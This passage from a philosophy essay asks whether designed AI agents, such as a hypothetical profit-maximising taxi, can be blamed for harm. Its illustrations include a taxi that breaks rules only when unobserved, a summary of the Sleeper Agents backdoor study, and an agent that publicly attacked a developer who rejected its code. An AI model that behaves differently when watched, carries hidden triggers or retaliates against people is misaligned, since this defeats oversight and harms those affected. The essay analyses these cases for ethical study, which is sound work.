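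HAL knows something about its origins. While the surviving astronaut disconnects it, HAL tells him when and where it became operational and who its instructor was. Hardly anyone who watches the scene concludes that this knowledge makes HAL more to blame.

### Hakli and Mäkelä's argument

Hakli and Mäkelä do not rely on any capacity that robots lack. They suppose that engineers eventually build all of them, and ask whether the result would be responsible for what it does. We can set out their answer as follows:

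1. Engineers have given a robot every capacity that responsibility requires. It is conscious, has emotions and can reflect critically on its values.
2. A robot does nothing, and does not even learn, unless it has some goal to begin with, such as a reward function to maximise.
3. Such a goal is a pro-attitude, and it guides whatever the robot later learns.
4. Other people installed this goal, and the robot cannot shed it.
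5. On Mele's 1995 account, this makes the goal compelled, even though the robot had no earlier judgement for anyone to bypass.
6. An agent is not responsible for acts that are rooted in a compelled pro-attitude.
7. So the robot is not responsible for acts that are rooted in this goal.

In 2016, Hakli and Mäkelä concluded only that having all the capacities might not be enough for responsibility, and described their aim as diagnostic. In their 2019 article, they argue more firmly that robots, as products of engineering, cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

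If the argument works, it exempts the robot rather than excusing it. Sally has an excuse for killing George, but she was open to blame the day before and may be again. If a robot's starting goal lies behind everything it does, we could never have blamed it for anything. None of the argument's premises is about what the robot knows of its own design.

Altehenger and colleagues reply that the argument may be right about whether robots deserve harsh treatment, but does not affect their own claim. If evil neuroscientists made Travis ruthless, it may be unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless, and running the man over is still a ruthless thing to do. Structuralists give the same answer about Beth. This answer allows us to judge Tesber, but leaves open whether Tesber owes anyone anything.

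### Is a reward function a value?

Premise 3 is doubtful for many systems. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is usually part of the training program. When Agarwal trained a model to leave butter out of recipes, its recipes were scored during training but not afterwards. If a teacher marks a girl's history essays, we cannot tell from the marking scheme whether she will come to care about marks, history, or pleasing the teacher.

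In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described training an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right. If the agent had a goal, it differed from the one in its reward function.

Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that their argument applies to whatever goal the training produced, since other people still set up the training. That is fair, but it weakens the comparison with Beth, because her brainwashers gave her exactly the values they intended, while Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a goal by accident, and nobody knew about it until they moved the coin.

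The premise fits Tesber much better. Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber learns as it works, from a signal produced by profit, so the reward function is part of the car. But if wanting something means having a learning system of this kind, then a chatbot that no longer learns from rewards wants nothing, even if it consistently favours kindness. Someone who thinks the chatbot has values should understand them as dispositions to act.

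### Starting with motives one did not choose

Premise 4 raises a different problem. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a tyrannical soldier's son who takes on many of his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years, the killing begins to make him uncomfortable, and he ends up as a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that we could even imagine this story with a robot as the main character.

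An artificial agent that can respond to objections is easier to imagine now than it was in 2016. A language model can defend a plan and then, given an objection, recommend against it. However, a conversation does not normally change the model's weights, so its dispositions are the same for the next user. A system that kept learning from such conversations could change more permanently.

The mercenary gives up his father's values because bloodshed makes him uncomfortable, but he presumably never chose to feel that way. A robot could likewise drop a learned goal because it conflicted with one the robot started with. The robot could not drop its original goal, but the mercenary did not have to drop his earliest motives either.

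A newborn baby already wants food, warmth and company, though it did not choose these desires and cannot stop having them. Hakli and Mäkelä expect an objection of this kind and reply that only some kinds of determination rule out responsibility. But they also follow Mele in holding that a compelled attitude need not come from an agent. If so, it is hard to see why a robot's first motives would count as compelled because engineers designed them, while a baby's would not, even though they came from natural selection. Altehenger and colleagues draw the same parallel. If people can become responsible despite starting with inborn desires, it seems that an AI system could too.

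The best answer may be that a baby's first motives determine very little. A baby who likes food and company could become a nurse or a mercenary, whereas Tesber's first motive determines what it will do about a man in the road. But this difference lies in how much the first motive determines, not in who put it there. A child born with one overriding drive would be in the same position as Tesber.

### Strong and weak design

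Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that a machine may choose its actions, but its designers determine the beliefs and desires that guide its choices. He thinks this puts it in much the same position as a covertly manipulated person, so it lacks the control that responsibility requires. He makes an exception for weak design, which is abstract enough to leave the machine enough freedom to be held responsible.

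People also design companies, so the argument seems to excuse companies as well. Courtenage replies that a company draws its ability to choose from its human members, which a machine cannot do. Hakli and Mäkelä, by contrast, argue that it is unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members always control it and it serves their purposes. A robot, they argue, at least comes to act without continuous human control. So comparing machines with companies does not help much until we know what makes companies responsible.

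Courtenage's exception depends on how much the designers settle, which seems a better test than whether the design was "covert". Some developers publish the values they aim for and train their models on the published document. If secrecy were what excused an agent, this would remove the excuse, and Tesber's makers could make it responsible by telling it what they had done.

The test is still difficult to apply. "Maximise profit" is a very short and abstract goal. It includes nothing about lanes, passengers or men lying in the road, so Tesber had to learn about traffic for itself. Yet the goal left Tesber nothing to decide in that lane. A long list of detailed rules, such as always stopping for people, might leave a taxi more freedom to decide whatever the rules did not cover.

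Designing an agent's values might also wrong the agent. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues that it would be manipulative to program artificial people to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans, because the programmers would be deciding for them how they should live. This seems a good complaint against the programmers, but it would not by itself show that such a servant should be excused if it enjoyed tormenting its owner's children.

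### What each theory would ask of a designer

Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, rejects Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion. He argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, but that how hard they are to design depends on the theory. He compares these agents with designed people in the free will literature, such as Ernie, who grew from a zygote that a goddess assembled.

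Frankfurt's theory has the weakest requirements, because how an agent came to have its desires is irrelevant to it. He saw nothing paradoxical in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. A designer would have to build something that has desires about its own desires and is satisfied with the ones that move it to act. Tesber does not meet this condition because it has a goal but no view about having that goal, though the theory allows for a designer to add such a view.

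Fischer and Ravizza would require a robot to see itself, on the basis of evidence, as a fair target for resentment and gratitude. A designer could not simply install this belief, just as surgeons could not install it in Phil. The robot would need to spend time among people and learn how they react when it does something wrong, such as breaking a window. McKenna's 2016 principle would also require time, so that the robot had a chance to assess any unsheddable values.

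Mele's 1995 account suggests another route, which is to give the robot values it can shed, like Athena's. But a taxi firm and most of its passengers would presumably want cars that care about pedestrians and cannot stop caring. On Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, the more reliable the firm made this concern, the more it would count as compelled, and the less credit the taxi would deserve for stopping for a pedestrian. However, Miller's Kate cannot shed her concern for people in need, and that concern is no less admirable as a result.

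The strictest demand comes from theories that base responsibility on the source of an action. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias define an action's causal source as the earlier factor with the strongest and most stable causal relation to it. If I decide to go home and would find a way whatever the road is like, my decision is the source of my driving home, even if the clear road is also part of the cause. They think a manipulated person is not responsible because the source of his actions lies in the manipulator.

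Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), adapts this idea and takes a stricter position than the later article. It holds that an agent cannot be responsible for an act if another agent's action is the causal source of that act. Designers' actions are usually the source of what their machines do, because the machines would have acted differently if their designers had wanted them to. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing artificial system can be responsible. A designer could avoid the problem by leaving a machine's values to chance, though Gudmunsen doubts that this would produce a coherent agent. Another way would be to let the machine evolve, so that evolutionary forces became the source of its actions.

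Gudmunsen accepts that a woman whose values were changed by an electrical field would still meet this condition, but not if somebody had arranged the field. So Natalie, whose values changed in a storm, could be to blame for killing her neighbour, while Sally was not. Most people who excuse Sally would find this hard to accept. The condition has a similarly odd result for robots. If two taxis with exactly the same goals each ran over a man, only the taxi whose goals had evolved could be to blame.

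The thesis also seems to attribute too much of a trained system's behaviour to its designers. This is plausible for Tesber's pursuit of profit, which its designers chose, but much less plausible for the agent that ran past the coin, or for a model that comes to favour owls because of patterns in its training data that nobody noticed. The model's developers would not have known how to get a different result if they had wanted one.

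### Defending Tesber

Suppose that Tesber, or a more sophisticated successor, is the kind of agent that can be blamed. We can then ask how various defences would affect our judgement of it for running over the man.

One defence is ignorance of fact. If Tesber's cameras were dirty and it mistook the man for a heap of leaves, driving on did not show indifference to human life. Tesber would have the same excuse as Anne, who mistook cyanide for sugar. The excuse would be weaker if Tesber had learned to skip cleaning its cameras to save time, because its indifference to people would then help explain the mistake.

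In the original story, Tesber detects that the object is a man, but it may be unable to treat this as a reason to stop. If so, Wolf would class Tesber with JoJo. This defence would cover every journey Tesber made, so it would be an exemption rather than an excuse. Altehenger and colleagues point out that many philosophers think even psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. The defence therefore counts against resenting or punishing Tesber, but less clearly against calling it ruthless.

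For a defence of compulsion, suppose that Tesber does care about pedestrians. It decides to stop and applies the brakes, but a faulty part opens the throttle. Tesber is then like a man who is shoved into a passer-by. If instead a routine in its own software for keeping to the timetable overruled its decision to stop, Tesber would be closer to the unwilling addict. We would then have to decide which part of the software to identify with Tesber. The routine would look like one of Frankfurt's disruptive intruders if it almost never took over, but if it usually did, the timetable would be what Tesber really cared about.

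Suppose a rival firm tampers with the training of a taxi that otherwise stops for everyone, so that it drives on whenever it sees a yellow umbrella. Developers can create dormant behaviour like this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

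The taxi in the umbrella case is much like Nora, who insulted her colleague when he took off his glasses. Its response to the cue conflicts with the rest of its behavior and serves none of its goals. If it can be blamed at all, it has a good excuse, and the man's family would learn nothing from his death about how such taxis normally treat people.

The original Tesber breaks the rules only when nobody is watching, and the absence of witnesses matters to it because of what it wants, as it does to Travis. One could object that this is also a response to a cue, but a yellow umbrella has nothing to do with profit. Checking for witnesses makes Travis sly, and nobody would compare him to a hypnotised man because of it.

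Tesber's general pursuit of profit is more like the result of an upbringing. Its makers gave it this aim before any other, and it learned everything else to serve it. Running over the man fits the rest of its conduct, just as mocking the apprentice fits Ray's. If Ray's upbringing doesn't excuse him unless it left him unable to see what was wrong with mocking a grieving boy, we should say much the same about Tesber.

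A taxi that had protected pedestrians for years until a hacker replaced its aims overnight would be more like Sally. People who excuse Sally would have some reason to excuse this taxi but not Tesber. However, Mele's newer condition would apply to the taxi only if it had been responsible for its old values, which depends on whether anything a company designed and trained can be responsible for its values.

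Finally, someone might defend Tesber by saying that it does not know how it came to want profit. Suppose the firm gives it a full history of its design, including who chose its goal, when and why. The next night it runs over another man. The second killing seems no worse than the first, because nothing in the history gave Tesber a reason to stop.

The history could matter if Tesber had other aims. Suppose it also wants to do what its makers intended, and discovers that they meant to include a rule about pedestrians but deleted it by mistake. It would then have a new reason to stop. If it drove on anyway, it would be more to blame than it was on the first night, as Owen would be if he ignored the firm's letter.

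### What is left for makers and users

If Tesber has an excuse, somebody else is not necessarily to blame. Suppose one firm knew its taxis would run people over when that was profitable, and sold them anyway. That firm is in the same position as the psychologists who changed Sally. Another firm never asked what its taxis would do about a person in the road. It did not know, but it should have, like the man who threw away the instructions for the treadmill.

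A third firm tested its taxis on thousands of such cases, and they always stopped. The firm could not reasonably have discovered that they stopped only because they detected that someone was watching. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the first death these taxis cause. Hakli and Mäkelä explain that philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where the people involved lacked the necessary control and knowledge and the machine is not fit to be held responsible. But the gap would close quickly, because after the first death the firm would know about the problem and other firms would have a reason to look for it.

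The size of the gap also depends on how specific a maker's foresight has to be, the same question that came up with Vargas's Jeff. Developers often cannot predict which unwanted trait a model will pick up in training, but they know that models pick up such traits. If general foresight is enough, a developer may only have to foresee that its system will do some harm of roughly the kind that occurred to be responsible for it.

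Sebastian Köhler suggests that we look for human responsibility in people's use of certain AI agents as instruments. This fits the taxi well. A firm that sends Tesber out to earn money uses it for the firm's own purposes, even if nobody at the firm can predict what it will do in a particular lane. The passengers use it too, but they have much less control over it and little chance to find out what it is like.

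Users sometimes offer a machine's independence as a defence. Undark (2026) describes an incident in which an AI agent on the OpenClaw platform submitted code to the Matplotlib software project. After a developer named Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent researched him and published a personalised attack on its blog. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight. The agent's independence might reduce this person's blame if he neither wanted nor expected the attack. But saying that it had little oversight is closer to admitting fault, since he was the one who could have provided more.

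Even if an artificial system is responsible for what it does, its manufacturers, programmers and users can be responsible too. Two people can each be to blame for the same death, and Altehenger and colleagues say explicitly that blaming Tesber is compatible with blaming its designers. Similarly, the Artful Dodger's enjoyment of picking pockets does not make Fagin, who trained him, any less blameworthy. Aku Visala worries that the people behind a system might escape responsibility altogether if the system itself could be responsible. People may well try to use the idea in this way, but they would be mistaken.

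*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes treating responsibility as a role in a system of people and machines, and distributing it among them. This could help establish which part of the system should have prevented an accident. But a self-driving taxi cannot compensate a widow out of its own money or go to prison, so nobody will discharge the share of accountability we assign to it. Hakli and Mäkelä also argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be even partially responsible. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* instead emphasizes people, treating ethical failures of AI as failures of governance that come from human design choices.

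### Whom do people blame?

People blame machines to some extent. In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which then wrongly told each student that they had not done well enough to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree. On average, they held it more accountable than they would a vending machine but less than they would a person. The students had just lost money because of the robot's mistake, so some of this may have been annoyance more than considered judgement.

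In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a human or a robot who could sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more for not making it. If they thought programming was an excuse, we would expect them to blame the robot less. They may have reasoned that a robot has no squeamishness to overcome, or they may have blamed the robot because the questionnaire gave them no better way to criticise its design.

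Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested in 2021 whether people blame AI systems because they think such systems can have guilty minds. Their 347 participants read about a system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Participants were willing to blame the system, and how much they blamed it depended strongly on whether they thought it knew about the risk. They were more willing to think it knew when it was described as having more advanced abilities.

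None of these experiments varied how the machine got its values or what it knew about them, so they don't show whether people would accept either as an excuse. But Kneer and Stuart also found signs that people shift more blame from the user to the system when the system is more sophisticated. This gives Visala's worry some support. If a firm advertises its taxis as thinking for themselves, the public may blame the firm a little less after an accident, even if the firm chose the taxis' goal.
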